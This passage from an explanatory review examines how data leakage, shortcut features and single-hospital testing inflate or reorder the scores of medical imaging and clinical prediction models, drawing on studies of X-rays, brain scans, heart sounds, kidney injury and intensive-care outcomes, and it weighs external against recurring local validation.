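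| Brain tumours, MobileNetV2 | 0.925 | 0.971 | 0.046 |
| Brain tumours, EfficientNet-B0 | 0.925 | 0.967 | 0.042 |
| Brain tumours, DenseNet121 | 0.946 | 0.977 | 0.032 |
| Leukemia, boosted trees | 0.880 | 0.920 | 0.039 |
| Leukemia, support vector machine | 0.878 | 0.916 | 0.039 |

Random division of the data raised every score by three to five points, several times the median gap of one point (0.01) between the top two methods in conference papers. It also made the brain networks look better calibrated. The average gap between ResNet50's confidence and its accuracy shrank from 0.032 to 0.003, so a reader could mistake its probabilities for near-perfect ones.

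Earlier papers on the same leukemia images report accuracies as high as 97.9% with random splits. Two papers that used the original competition's held-out patients report F1 scores of 0.88 to 0.90, and the best network in the 2026 benchmark had an AUROC of 0.882 on 28 new people. The metrics and networks differ, so the gap is only a rough guide to how much random splits inflate the scores. The benchmark paper predicts that fine-tuned networks gain more from leakage than the two classifiers in the table, since they can memorise how one person's cells took up the stain, but it does not test this.

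The inflation can be much larger. *Eye-Specific Supervision and Fellow-Eye Leakage Audit for Multi-Disease Binocular Fundus Recognition* (2026) cites an experiment in which randomly dividing brain slices between training and test sets inflated test accuracy for Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease by 29% to 55%. This is probably because a single slice reveals little about early dementia, so a model gains more from recognising the person than it does with tumours, which are usually visible on the slices chosen to show them. The paper also cites a review which found that more than half of the surveyed Alzheimer's studies using convolutional networks may have had some form of leakage. Eye datasets have a similar problem when one of a person's eyes is in the training set and the other is in the test set.

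Li and Oluwadare also tried to find out what the networks gain when the same patient appears in both the training and test sets. They kept the test slices fixed and replaced some training slices from other patients with slices from the test patients. For ResNet50, this raised balanced accuracy by 0.059 in one fold and by 0.002 in another, and only the larger gain remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Slices from one patient share a scanner and a tumour location as well as an identity, and the experiment could not separate the effects of these.

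### Leaks through preparation, tuning and inputs

In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) gathered 22 papers that document errors in machine learning research across 17 fields. Leakage appeared in every field and affected 294 studies in total. They sort leakage into eight types, several of which arise before training begins.

One type of leak is choosing inputs before splitting the patients into training and test sets. Suppose a team has 100 patients, half of them ill, and 1,000 blood measurements unrelated to the illness. The measurement that best fits the diagnoses will have an AUROC of about 0.69 by luck. If the team picks it using all 100 patients and then splits them, it will still score about 0.69 on the test patients, because their data helped determine the choice. On new patients it would score 0.5. Oversampling, which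 copies or imitates cases of a rare disease to balance the classes, causes a similar leak if it comes before the split, because copies of one case can end up in both sets.

Tuning on the test set is harder to spot in a published paper. A team that checks the test score after each change and keeps the changes that raise it is using the test set as a validation set, even though the model never trains on those patients. Cross-validation is especially prone to this problem because every patient is used for testing at some point, which leaves none for a final check.

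Some inputs exist only because a doctor has already made the diagnosis. Kapoor and Narayanan mention a study that predicted high blood pressure partly from whether the patient took drugs for it. The radiology reports that Raju and colleagues fed to their fusion model are a milder case. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube into the chest, so many X-rays labelled "collapsed lung" show the tube. A network that detects the tubes would score well but miss the untreated patients in an emergency department, who are the ones who need the diagnosis. Splitting the data by patient does not fix this, and neither would testing at another hospital that treats the condition the same way.

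The label can also depend on an input. In the thyroid study, cancer in the sentinel node was an input, and it also led surgeons to remove more nodes, which gave them more chances to find cancer. Some of the link between the sentinel node and further spread may therefore come from where the surgeons looked, and a random split would preserve that link in both the training and test data.

### Networks that recognised the hospital

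*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) is the best-known demonstration of a shortcut in medical imaging. The study used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. The pneumonia label was positive for 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital and 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). A network trained on both had an AUROC of 0.931 on a pooled test set, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images and 0.733 on the NIH images when they were tested separately.

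The pooled score is higher because, in nearly three quarters of the pairs used to calculate it, the patient with pneumonia comes from Mount Sinai and the patient without it from the NIH. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image gets all of those pairs right without any information about lungs, and Zech and colleagues found that this rule alone had an AUROC of 0.861. A network could easily follow the rule, since one that they trained to identify the hospital was right for more than 99.9% of the images from these two systems. The metal tokens that technicians place beside the patient to mark left and right were strong clues, but most other regions of the image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

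They then built training sets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were spread across the two sites, with half the patients from each and an overall rate of 5%:

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai and the NIH | AUROC, pooled test set | AUROC, third hospital system |
|---|---|---|
| 5% and 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% and 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% and 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

As the link between hospital and disease grew stronger, the network did better on the internal test and worse elsewhere. The third system had only 39 pneumonia cases, so the scores in the last column are imprecise, but the internal gains are far too large to be due to chance.

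Using data from one hospital does not remove the problem. Within Mount Sinai, a network correctly identified whether a portable X-ray came from the wards or the emergency department in all 6,254 test images, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The researchers only discovered later, by looking at the images, that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers and that the emergency department's images had inverted colours.

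During the pandemic, many teams built COVID-19 datasets by taking positive and negative X-rays from different sources, so any difference between the sources predicted the diagnosis exactly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, recreated this flaw by taking positive X-rays from journal figures and websites and negative ones from a single American hospital. Their networks lost half of their performance on X-rays from Spain. Swapping the left-right markers between a positive and a negative image shifted the prediction for each towards the other diagnosis, by much more than swapping random patches of the same size.

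### Nine classifiers for pneumonia in children

*Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims*, from September 2026, examines one widely used collection in detail. The Kermany dataset has 5,216 training X-rays of children and an official test set of 624. The researchers removed exact duplicates and set aside some of the training patients for validation. They trained eight pretrained networks and one small convolutional network from scratch, with three seeds each. They also ran each pretrained network with its pretrained layers frozen, so that only the final layer learned from the X-rays. The sensitivities and specificities below are for the fully trained networks, with decision thresholds chosen on the validation patients:

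| Network | AUROC, frozen | AUROC, fine-tuned | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.932 | 0.974 | 0.996 | 0.626 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 0.938 | 0.970 | 0.994 | 0.646 |
| Swin-T | 0.950 | 0.969 | 0.995 | 0.623 |
| VGG-16 | 0.906 | 0.957 | 0.996 | 0.606 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.909 | 0.949 | 0.984 | 0.671 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.946 | 0.946 | 0.992 | 0.557 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.846 | 0.909 | 0.967 | 0.569 |
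| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.790 | 0.893 | 0.963 | 0.605 |
| Small network, from scratch | – | 0.748 | 0.881 | 0.512 |

Fine-tuning changed the AUROC by 0.044 on average and by as much as 0.103. The paper compares this with a spread of only 0.026 between the eight pretrained networks, but the scores in its table range from 0.893 to 0.974, a spread of 0.081. A spread is the largest of the 28 gaps between pairs of networks, so it isn't directly comparable with an average change of 0.044. The average gap between two fine-tuned networks is 0.034, so the paper's point that training policy matters as much as architecture still holds, though by a smaller margin than it reports. The ranking also depends on the policy, with DenseNet-121 second among the frozen networks and sixth among the fine-tuned ones.

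The researchers then trained boosted trees on properties of the image files, such as dimensions, size and compression settings, with no pixel data. This classifier reached a balanced accuracy of 0.992 in five-fold cross-validation within the training images, but 0.496, or chance level, on the official test set. The training images of healthy and sick children had evidently gone through different processing, and the official test images did not share this pattern.

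If a team pools all the images and splits them again at random, its test set will contain the same pattern. Two published studies that pooled the data reported accuracies of 0.937 and 0.988, while the best network here had 0.858 on the official test set. The studies used different models and thresholds, so the shortcut may explain only part of that difference. The networks cannot read file sizes, because they receive only resized pixels. They could plausibly pick up traces of the processing in those pixels, but this is unproven.

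In another test, the researchers trained a classifier to tell training images from official test images. Its AUROC was 0.697 overall and 0.898 for the healthy children, compared with 0.542 when they applied it to their own training and validation patients. The healthy test images were therefore quite unlike the healthy training images, which fits the low specificities in the table. With thresholds that worked best on the validation patients, the pretrained networks wrongly flagged between 33% and 44% of the healthy children in the test set. Those thresholds still improved balanced accuracy by an average of 0.090 over the default of 0.5. Setting the threshold on the test labels, which is not legitimate, would have added another 0.083. Correcting the predicted probabilities on validation data reduced the average calibration error only from 0.172 to 0.169, and the error rose in 9 of 26 runs.

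The shortcut happened to fail on the Kermany test set, but it worked on the official test set in a companion study of brain scans by the same team. In *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak*, Vangala, Guda and colleagues (2026) studied a popular collection whose scans without a tumour came from a different source than most of the scans with one. Boosted trees trained on file properties told the two groups apart with a balanced accuracy of 0.959 on the official test set, against 0.967 for a fine-tuned ResNet-50 and 0.989 for the best network. A score of 0.967 is therefore no evidence that a network trained on this collection recognises tumours, though it may well do so.

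### Can these faults change which model wins?

Faults in a dataset distort a comparison when they raise some models' scores more than others. A more flexible model may exploit leaks and shortcuts better than a simple one, and so score higher without being better at recognizing the disease.

Two results from outside medicine suggest that a complex model's lead can come from how the data were prepared or split. Kapoor and Narayanan re-examined research on predicting civil wars, where complex models seemed far better than logistic regression. Every paper they reviewed that made this claim contained leakage, and after they corrected it, the complex models had no substantial lead. *Refnd* (2026) compares a linear model with a small neural network on biological sequences. With a random split, the correlation between predicted and true values was 0.599 for the linear model and 0.664 for the network.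 With a split that kept similar sequences on the same side, both fell to about 0.51 and the linear model was slightly ahead. These are averages over ten splits.

The evidence from medical images is weaker. In the leukemia benchmark, random splitting added the same 0.039 to both classifiers. Earlier publications had suggested that more complex models may be especially prone to shortcuts, but when DeGrave and colleagues tested this with simpler models, a logistic regression on fixed image features dropped at least as much on outside data as the large network. Li and Oluwadare found that DenseNet121 scored higher than ResNet50 when the data were split by patient, but lower when they were split randomly. This reversal did not recur with three new splits or two new training seeds, so it was probably chance.

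Leakage has clearly raised scores in medical imaging, but its effect on how models rank is well supported only for comparisons between flexible and linear models, such as when a paper reports that a new network beats logistic regression. Among similar networks in the brain tumour study, the inflation varied from 0.032 to 0.046. That difference of 0.014 could reverse the order of two models with similar scores, although the uncertainty around each figure is larger than 0.014.

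Data leakage may help multimodal models more than image-only ones. *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (2026) argues that when a benchmark pairs microscope slides with text, each patient who appears in both the training and test sets adds a whole written record to the training data as well as an image. The model may then answer correctly by recalling a memorised report. An image-only baseline can't do this, so the multimodal model could gain a lead that the text would not give it on new patients.

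### Checks that need no new data

The most basic check researchers can run on a dataset they already have is to split it by patient before doing anything else, and to fit every later step, from filling in missing values to choosing inputs, on the training patients only. This requires patient identifiers, which public copies of datasets often lack. Vangala and colleagues recovered some by matching the brain scans to an older release. Of the 201 test images they could trace, 192 had another slice from the same patient in the training set.

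Uncertainty should also be estimated by patient. In the leukemia benchmark, resampling the 28 test patients instead of their 1,867 cell images gave an interval of 0.767 to 0.934 for the best network's AUROC.

Searching for duplicates catches a different problem, test images that also appear in the training set. Vangala and colleagues shrank every image to 64 by 64 pixels, correlated each test image with each training image, and counted a correlation of 0.98 or more as a duplicate. In the main brain collection, 460 of the 1,600 test images had a duplicate in the training set. A standard image-fingerprinting method was useless for this purpose because it could not reliably tell chest X-rays apart. It flagged 93% of the children's X-rays in a test set that had no such duplicates.

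Removing the duplicates does not prove that a benchmark is sound. When Vangala and colleagues dropped the 460 images from the test set, the nine networks kept the same ranking, and their balanced accuracy rose by 0.009 on average. But the other slices from the same patients were still in the training set, and the difference between the sources remained.

Researchers can test for shortcuts by training a baseline model only on non-medical information, such as file properties, the hospital, the scanner model or the date. The baseline should use the same data split as the networks. If it scores close to them, results on that dataset cannot show whether the networks detect the disease. A baseline score at chance rules out only shortcuts based on the features the researchers included.

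Masking part of the image is a variant of this check. Li and Oluwadare hid the tumour from their trained networks, and balanced accuracy was still between 0.80 and 0.93. When they showed only the tumour, it was 0.36 to 0.48, compared with 0.33 for guessing. The networks were not trained on masked images, which could explain some of the drop, and a tumour's position in the brain is legitimate evidence about its type. Even so, these results would give a team good reason to find out what its networks rely on.

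Another quick check is to train a classifier to tell training images from test images. The pneumonia study passed all the images through a frozen pretrained network, fitted a logistic regression to the features, and repeated this with shuffled labels to confirm that chance gives an AUROC of about 0.5. A high AUROC means that the test set differs from the training data, so thresholds and calibration may not carry over. A low AUROC does not rule out shortcuts, because a random split nearly always gives a value near 0.5, even when both parts share the same flaws.

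## Does the ranking hold at another hospital?

Even with a clean split and fair baselines, every patient in a single-dataset comparison comes from the same source. Supporting claim 4, that a model is better at other hospitals, requires patients from elsewhere, because hospitals differ in whom they treat, which machines they use and what they count as a case. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* (Winkler, Zsidai and colleagues, 2025) gives an invented example. A team trains a model to predict infection after knee replacement at a private clinic with fairly young, healthy patients. A public hospital where many patients have other illnesses then adopts it.

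Testing models at a new hospital can lower all their scores, and it can also change their ranking. Suppose models A and B score 0.91 and 0.90 at the original hospital. If they score 0.84 and 0.83 at the new one, A is still ahead and claim 4 still holds. If they score 0.82 and 0.85, the paper recommended the wrong model for that hospital. Most research on external testing measures only the drop in scores, which matters to anyone who plans to use a model but reveals little about whether the ranking holds.

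### Kinds of external test

| Test | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Later period at the same hospital | Patients, and sometimes scanners, staff and guidelines | Location, referral area, most record-keeping |
| Leave-one-hospital-out | Hospital, several times over | Data format and label definitions, usually |
| Held-out site | Hospital, once | Often the study protocol and label definitions |
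| Independent dataset | Nearly everything, sometimes including the meaning of the label | The task, in name |

In leave-one-hospital-out testing, a team with data from several hospitals trains a model on all but one, tests it on the remaining one, and repeats until every hospital has been used for testing. This gives a score for each hospital, so readers can see how much the scores vary. As in cross-validation, each score comes from a different trained model.

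A held-out site is a single hospital whose data the team keeps out of training and uses only for the final test. Testing at one hospital costs less than testing at several, but that hospital's cases may be unusually easy or hard.

An independent dataset, one that other people collected for their own purposes, is the hardest test of a model. Its results are also the hardest to interpret, because a low score may mean that the model failed or that the two datasets were built to answer different questions.

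Authors use the term "external validation" loosely. Pinto Neto and Pinho (2026), in *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers*, counted a test as external only if its data came from a different cohort, site or dataset than the training data. A held-out part of the original dataset did not count, however large.

### The evidence from photographs

The best evidence that rankings carry over comes from ordinary photographs. For years, researchers ranked image classifiers by their accuracy on the same test images from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled images. Many suspected that the field had fitted its designs to that one test set. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested existing classifiers on new images, which they collected by following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by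 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10, another labelled image collection. But the order of the classifiers largely held, and the better ones were slightly further ahead on the new images than on the old.

Later work strengthened the case. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the ImageNet drop to how the new images were selected, and estimated that only about 3.6 percentage points remained unexplained. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, compared many models on many pairs of old and new data and usually found a nearly linear relationship between a model's accuracy on the old data and its accuracy on the new.

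If medical data behaved this way, scores would fall at a new hospital, but the best model on the original dataset would still be the best one there. There are two reasons to doubt this. First, Recht and colleagues built their new test sets to imitate the old ones, with the same categories and similar labelling instructions, whereas hospitals don't try to match each other's data. Second, their classifiers covered years of progress, so many were ten or more points apart. Models in a medical imaging paper are typically one point apart, and models that close can swap ranks even if the overall trend holds.

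One of the exceptions that Miller and colleagues reported was Camelyon17, a collection of lymph node slides from five hospitals. Accuracy on the original source was a much weaker predictor of accuracy at a new hospital in this dataset.

### Heart sounds from three sources

In *Cross-Dataset Generalization in Phonocardiogram Murmur Classification*, Kutlu and Çolak (2026) tested this with recordings of heart sounds. They trained eleven approaches with five-fold cross-validation on 753 patients from CirCor DigiScope, a collection of children's recordings in which experts had marked murmurs. They then ran the trained models, unchanged, on two other public collections. One, the mixed set, has 3,240 recordings, mostly from adults, which several teams made with different equipment. The other, the uniform set, has 1,000 recordings made under one protocol, 200 of normal hearts and 200 of each of four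 valve diseases.

The approaches included two older methods, a support vector machine and a random forest, and several convolutional networks. CNN-BiLSTM follows a convolutional network with an LSTM that processes the recording in both directions. EfficientNet-B0 and MaxViT are image networks, which received a picture of the sound's frequencies over time. PCG-MambaConformer, the team's own fusion model, has four branches that process the raw signal and two kinds of picture made from it. All its inputs come from the same recording, so it is not multimodal in the strict sense. These are the AUROCs:

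| Approach | Children's recordings, cross-validation | Mixed external set | Uniform external set |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-BiLSTM | 0.903 | 0.727 | 0.806 |
| Hybrid-KAN | 0.900 | 0.571 | 0.909 |
| Hybrid-MLP | 0.889 | 0.508 | 0.882 |
| MaxViT | 0.865 | 0.729 | 0.821 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.862 | 0.738 | 0.485 |
| PCG-MambaConformer (fusion) | 0.862 | 0.601 | 0.985 |
| 1D-CNN | 0.832 | 0.513 | 0.891 |
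| 2D-CNN | 0.830 | 0.667 | 0.255 |
| ResNet1D | 0.823 | 0.579 | 0.852 |
| Random forest | 0.690 | 0.324 | – |
| Support vector machine | 0.670 | 0.305 | – |

The nine deep networks scored between 0.82 and 0.90 on the children's recordings, but none exceeded 0.738 on the mixed set. Their original ranking barely predicted their ranking on either external set. A rank correlation is 1 when two orders are identical and −1 when one reverses the other. It is 0.03 between the first and second columns and 0.16 between the first and third. Between the two external sets it is −0.65, so networks that did well on one tended to do badly on the other. These correlations are rough because they are based on only nine networks.

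The fusion model tied for fifth on the original hospital's data, ranked fifth on the mixed set and ranked first on the uniform set by 0.076. A paper that used only the uniform set could have reported a decisive win on outside data, even though the model trailed the best network by 0.137 on the mixed set.

Chance explains some of the changes in ranking, since many of the networks' confidence intervals on the children's recordings overlap and Kutlu and Çolak used one base seed. It cannot explain a fall from 0.862 to 0.485. The ranking did hold for the two older methods, which trailed every network by at least 0.13 on the children's recordings and came last again on the mixed set, with scores worse than guessing.

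The two external sets also differ in what "abnormal" means. In the uniform set, every abnormal recording comes from a patient with a valve disease that produces a murmur. In the mixed set, the label records a confirmed heart diagnosis, including coronary artery disease, which often causes no murmur. A murmur detector cannot identify disease in patients without murmurs, so the low ceiling on scores in the mixed set is partly due to how the recordings are labeled, not to the networks. Kutlu and Çolak attribute the 0.985 partly to clean, carefully selected recordings, and they decline to call either test clinical external validation.

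The fusion design probably contributed less to the win than the table suggests. When Kutlu and Çolak retrained the model with one branch at a time, each of the two branches that process the raw signal scored about 0.97 on the uniform set. At the standard threshold of 0.5, one of these branches correctly identified 83% of abnormal recordings and 98% of normal ones, compared with 72% and 99.5% for the full model. The full model's score of 0.985 comes from averaging the predictions of five trained versions, one per fold, which individually scored from 0.825 to 0.991.

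Kutlu and Çolak also ran the test in reverse for two of the networks, training them on the mixed set. CNN-BiLSTM scored higher than the fusion model on the children's recordings (0.677 to 0.612), and the fusion model scored higher on the uniform set (0.942 to 0.926). The rankings on the corresponding hard and easy tests were the same as before, but the fusion model's lead on the uniform set shrank from 0.179 to 0.016.

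Another experiment shows that tuning for the internal score can lower scores on other datasets. The team had labelled 131 training recordings abnormal because the expert could not rule out a murmur. Leaving them out raised the fusion model's AUROC from 0.862 to 0.948 on the internal data, but lowered it from 0.985 to 0.893 on the uniform set and from 0.601 to 0.447 on the mixed one. CNN-BiLSTM showed the same pattern. A team with only the children's data would have made this change and considered it an improvement.

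### Predicting kidney injury at three hospitals

Independent datasets may ask different questions, as the heart recordings did. A study of acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, comes closer to testing the same question elsewhere, because it applied one definition, based on a blood test for creatinine, at every site. Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning models for acute kidney injury prediction*, used 157,323 hospital admissions. They trained five models at Ilsan Hospital in South Korea and tested them at another South Korean hospital, in Chuncheon, and on MIMIC-IV, a public database from one hospital in Boston. The models predicted the injury at three horizons: at onset (0 hours), 48 hours before and 72 hours before. These are the AUROCs:

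| Model | Ilsan, 0 h | Chuncheon, 0 h | Chuncheon, 48 h | Chuncheon, 72 h | MIMIC-IV, 0 h | MIMIC-IV, 72 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 0.961 | 0.818 | 0.793 | 0.759 | 0.963 | 0.648 |
| LSTM with attention | 0.950 | 0.864 | 0.761 | 0.631 | 0.956 | 0.599 |
| Transformer | 0.924 | 0.912 | 0.822 | 0.776 | 0.962 | 0.713 |
| Boosted trees | 0.899 | 0.824 | 0.806 | 0.799 | 0.686 | 0.673 |
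| Logistic regression | 0.841 | 0.796 | 0.777 | 0.779 | 0.630 | 0.620 |

At Ilsan, the convolutional network ranked first, the LSTM second and the transformer third at all three horizons. A researcher with only the Ilsan data could have concluded that the convolutional network was consistently the best of the three.

In Chuncheon, the convolutional network did not score highest at any horizon. The LSTM scored 0.046 higher than it at onset, but 0.032 lower at 48 hours and 0.128 lower at 72 hours. The transformer scored highest at the first two horizons. At 72 hours, boosted trees outscored every network, and the LSTM scored far below logistic regression. Because Chuncheon had 68,615 admissions, the confidence intervals extend less than 0.01 on either side of each estimate, so random variation in which patients were sampled cannot explain these reversals.

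On MIMIC-IV, the networks scored between 0.956 and 0.963 at onset, compared with 0.686 for boosted trees and 0.630 for logistic regression. Lee and colleagues cite these figures in stating that deep learning substantially outperformed the baselines externally. That claim does not fit the results at Chuncheon, where boosted trees and the convolutional network scored about the same at onset.

The way Lee and colleagues selected patients may also have helped the networks on MIMIC-IV. Patients with kidney injury needed at least 72 hours of data before onset, while the others needed only 12 hours and had a median stay of 1.6 days. The length of the record alone would therefore separate many of the injured patients from the rest. A network that processes the whole sequence could use this difference more easily than boosted trees. The networks lost most of their advantage at 72 hours, when the last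 three days of data are unavailable, which fits this explanation but does not prove it.

The ranking also depended on how the models would be used. Lee and colleagues simulated continuous monitoring by making a new prediction every 12 hours. The convolutional network, which had the best single score at Ilsan, deteriorated the most. Its 72-hour version performed close to chance at all three hospitals. The transformer was the most stable.

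### Deaths in intensive care and breathing tubes for newborns

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning-based in-hospital mortality prediction*, trained five networks and a combination of them on diagnosis codes from 9,433 patients in MIMIC-IV. The Informer, a transformer variant for long sequences, had the best AUROC both internally (0.95) and on MIMIC-III, an older database (0.858). But on eICU, which covers 208 American hospitals, a plain LSTM had the best AUROC, 0.802, and the Informer was among the weaker models.

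Yan and colleagues call both tests external, but MIMIC-III comes from the same Boston hospital as MIMIC-IV, and its years (2001–2012) overlap with those of the training data (2008–2019). Testing on MIMIC-III is closer to testing on another period, possibly with some of the same patients. The Informer won this test but lost the one that used data from a different hospital.

The eICU test changed the time span of the data as well as the hospital. eICU covers only two years, and Yan and colleagues narrowed the MIMIC-IV records to a two-year span to match. The Informer may have lost because it had shorter histories to work with, which is their explanation.

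In a study of newborns, the top two models kept their places and the gaps between models widened. Park, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence algorithm to predict the requirement of neonatal endotracheal intubation*, trained seven models to predict which babies in intensive care would need a breathing tube within three hours. They used data from 432 babies at one South Korean hospital for training and tested the models on 174 babies at another. At the first hospital, the AUROCs ranged from 0.885 to 0.932, and a permutation test found no significant differences. At the second, the team's multimodal model, which combines clinical data with vital signs, still scored 0.934, while the others scored between 0.630 and 0.881. Park and colleagues found this lead statistically significant. Logistic regression rose from last place to third.

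This is the most favourable result for a new multimodal model among these studies, but the second hospital contributed only 14 babies who needed a tube. The reported sensitivities are all multiples of 1/92, which suggests 23 positive hourly records, each scored by four trained models. With 14 independent cases, the standard error of an AUROC near 0.93 is about 0.05, which is roughly the new model's lead over the second-best model. The new model's sensitivity fell from 0.85 to 0.67 at the second hospital.

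Testing at another hospital also cannot expose a leak of future information when the same processing is applied to both hospitals' data. Park and colleagues scaled each baby's vital signs by that baby's own average and spread over the first 72 hours. Those figures are not available three hours after admission, and they may reflect what happened after the baby received a tube. The second hospital's data were scaled the same way, so any advantage from the scaling would appear in both sets of scores.

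### When the order does hold

The ranking did hold in a September 2026 benchmark. *Performance evaluation of ARIMA, VAR, ANN, GRU, and LSTM* (Islam, Hanif and Kim, 2026) compared five models that forecast the next hour's heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure and oxygen level for intensive care patients. The study held out ten eICU hospitals one at a time, and the models ranked in the same order as in the ordinary test, with average errors of 0.106 for the LSTM, 0.119 for the GRU (a simpler recurrent network), 0.214 for an ordinary neural network, and 0.263 and 0.301 for two classical statistical methods.

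Most of those gaps are large. The LSTM's error was about a third of the worst method's, and a change of hospital is unlikely to overturn a difference of that size. But its lead over the GRU, 0.013, was about as large as the variation in its own error from one hospital to another. The LSTM also had the largest percentage increase in error of any model, 12.8% over the ordinary test, compared with 7.9% for the weakest method. The models had trained on the earlier part of each patient's stay and the ordinary test used the last part, so some of the increase probably comes from testing on new patients rather than from the new hospital.

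Bohlen, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare*, found that flexible models lost more performance in intensive care too. They used data from a university hospital in Dresden and from MIMIC-IV, trained six kinds of model on each dataset to predict death, a long stay and readmission, and tested them on the other. Boosted trees were often the best model on the dataset they were trained on, but on the other dataset the best was always either logistic regression or an explainable boosting machine, which learns a separate curve for each input and adds them up.

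For predicting death, logistic regression's AUROC fell by about 0.06 at another hospital, and a small neural network's fell by 0.10 to 0.12. The direction of transfer could matter more than the choice of model. For predicting long stays, AUROC fell by 0.15 to 0.20 when models trained in Boston were tested in Dresden, but by 0.01 to 0.09 in the other direction. Bohlen and colleagues confirmed the ranking with significance tests, but they treated 25 scores per model as independent results, although the scores came from five trained models and five overlapping test sets.

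Results from two hospitals are not enough to justify a preference for simple models. The older methods performed worst on the mixed heart recordings, and in the kidney study the transformer beat logistic regression at every horizon on MIMIC-IV. But in the lung cancer study, Cox regression did overtake CRUX, though only at the held-out hospital.

### How far scores usually fall

Reviews mostly compare each model's internal and external performance, so they can't show which model is better, but they do show how often performance drops. Yu, Mohajer and Eng (2022), in *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis*, compared internal and external results for 86 algorithms. About four in five did worse on external data, roughly half lost at least 0.05, and almost a quarter lost at least 0.10. *Radiology artificial intelligence*, another 2022 review, found an average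 loss of 6% in 77 studies, with results ranging from a 4% gain to a 44% loss. In that review, 22% of the studies lost more than 10%, close to Yu and colleagues' figure.

Most studies don't report both internal and external results. Pinto Neto and Pinho examined 264 studies that used machine learning to diagnose Parkinson's disease. The median accuracy of the best models was 95.3%, but only 20 studies had an external test. Internal and external performance could be compared in ten studies, and external performance was lower in eight of them. The sample favours highly cited papers, so the proportions may differ in the rest of the literature.

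The ranking can stay the same at a new hospital if all the models' performance drops by a similar amount. *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* (2025) tested models that judge whether a mass on a mammogram is malignant. Every model did worse on two outside datasets, losing an average of 0.12 in AUROC, and the paper describes the drop as independent of the model. Among these studies, this pattern is the closest medical parallel to ImageNet.

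### One hospital is one observation

Testing on 70,000 patients at one new hospital gives a precise answer for that hospital, but Claim 4 is about hospitals in general, so the sample size is one. In the kidney study, the convolutional network's lead over the LSTM varied between hospitals. At onset, it was 0.011 at Ilsan, −0.046 in Chuncheon and 0.007 on MIMIC-IV, with a standard deviation of about 0.03.

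Suppose that model A's lead over model B averages 0.02 across all hospitals and varies between them with the same standard deviation of 0.03. If the leads follow a normal distribution, B is the better model at about a quarter of hospitals. Testing more patients at a single hospital would not reveal this variation. The standard error of the average lead is 0.03/√k for k hospitals, so reducing it to 0.01 takes nine hospitals. Even a team that knew the average exactly could only predict a lead between about −0.04 and 0.08 at the next hospital.

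That last range is a prediction interval, which describes where the next result is likely to fall, unlike a confidence interval for the average. *Diagnostic Performance of Machine Learning for Systemic Lupus Erythematosus* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports both for studies that use machine learning to diagnose lupus, an autoimmune disease, or its complications. In the nine studies with an independent external test, the average sensitivity was 0.90, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.77 to 0.96 and a prediction interval of 0.32 to 0.99. A new study could therefore find that a model detects nearly every patient or misses about two thirds of them.

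The nine studies tested different models on three different diagnostic tasks, so the interval combines differences between models with differences between hospitals. The interval for a single model tested at different hospitals could be narrower.

The averages show almost none of this. Sensitivity was 0.92 in the 20 studies with only internal tests, just two points higher than in the external ones. Wang and colleagues describe performance as significantly different between the two groups, although the confidence intervals overlap. The difference in how widely the results could vary is more useful. Heterogeneity among the external studies also counted as low by the usual measure, I², which is the share of variation not due to chance. When studies are small and imprecise, a low share can still be a large amount of variation.

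### External or local validation?

Many researchers want external validation before anyone makes claims about a model's use. Wang and colleagues call for it to be done independently before clinical implementation, and Pinto Neto and Pinho would prioritize it over further gains in internal accuracy. Their main reason is that testing at another hospital can reveal shortcuts that an internal test misses, at least when the other hospital does not share them. It also gives journals and buyers some protection when they face many models, nearly all with excellent internal scores.

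The ranking can depend on which outside hospital is chosen. Different models ranked first on Kutlu and Çolak's two external datasets, and a team that tests on several could publish only the most favorable result. Even if a ranking holds at one outside hospital, that is weak evidence that it will hold at another. But a ranking that fails elsewhere may not matter to a hospital that built a model for its own patients and doesn't plan to share it.

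*External Validation of AI Models in Health Should Be Replaced with Recurring Local Validation* (Youssef, Pencina and colleagues, 2023) builds on these objections by proposing that each hospital test a model on its own patients before using it and at intervals afterward. The idea comes from software engineering, where teams monitor a model after release because the data it receives keep changing. On this view, a doctor in Dresden needs a local test to know whether the model works there today, even if it scored well in Boston.

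Bohlen and colleagues trained models to predict death on growing samples of Dresden patients, with and without 55,832 extra patients from the American MIMIC-IV dataset. Once the sample included about 500 Dresden patients, logistic regression did better without the American data. Explainable boosting machines reached that point at about 1,250 patients and boosted trees at about 4,250. A hospital with a few thousand suitable records may therefore get a better model by training a simple one on its own data than by importing a complex one.

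Small hospitals often lack the staff and labelled data for local testing, and many diseases are too rare for it to give a quick answer. The thyroid study in Chongqing found 37 cases of second-echelon spread in about seven months. At that rate, an annual test would include about 60 such cases, far too few to detect a modest decline in performance or to choose between two models with similar results.

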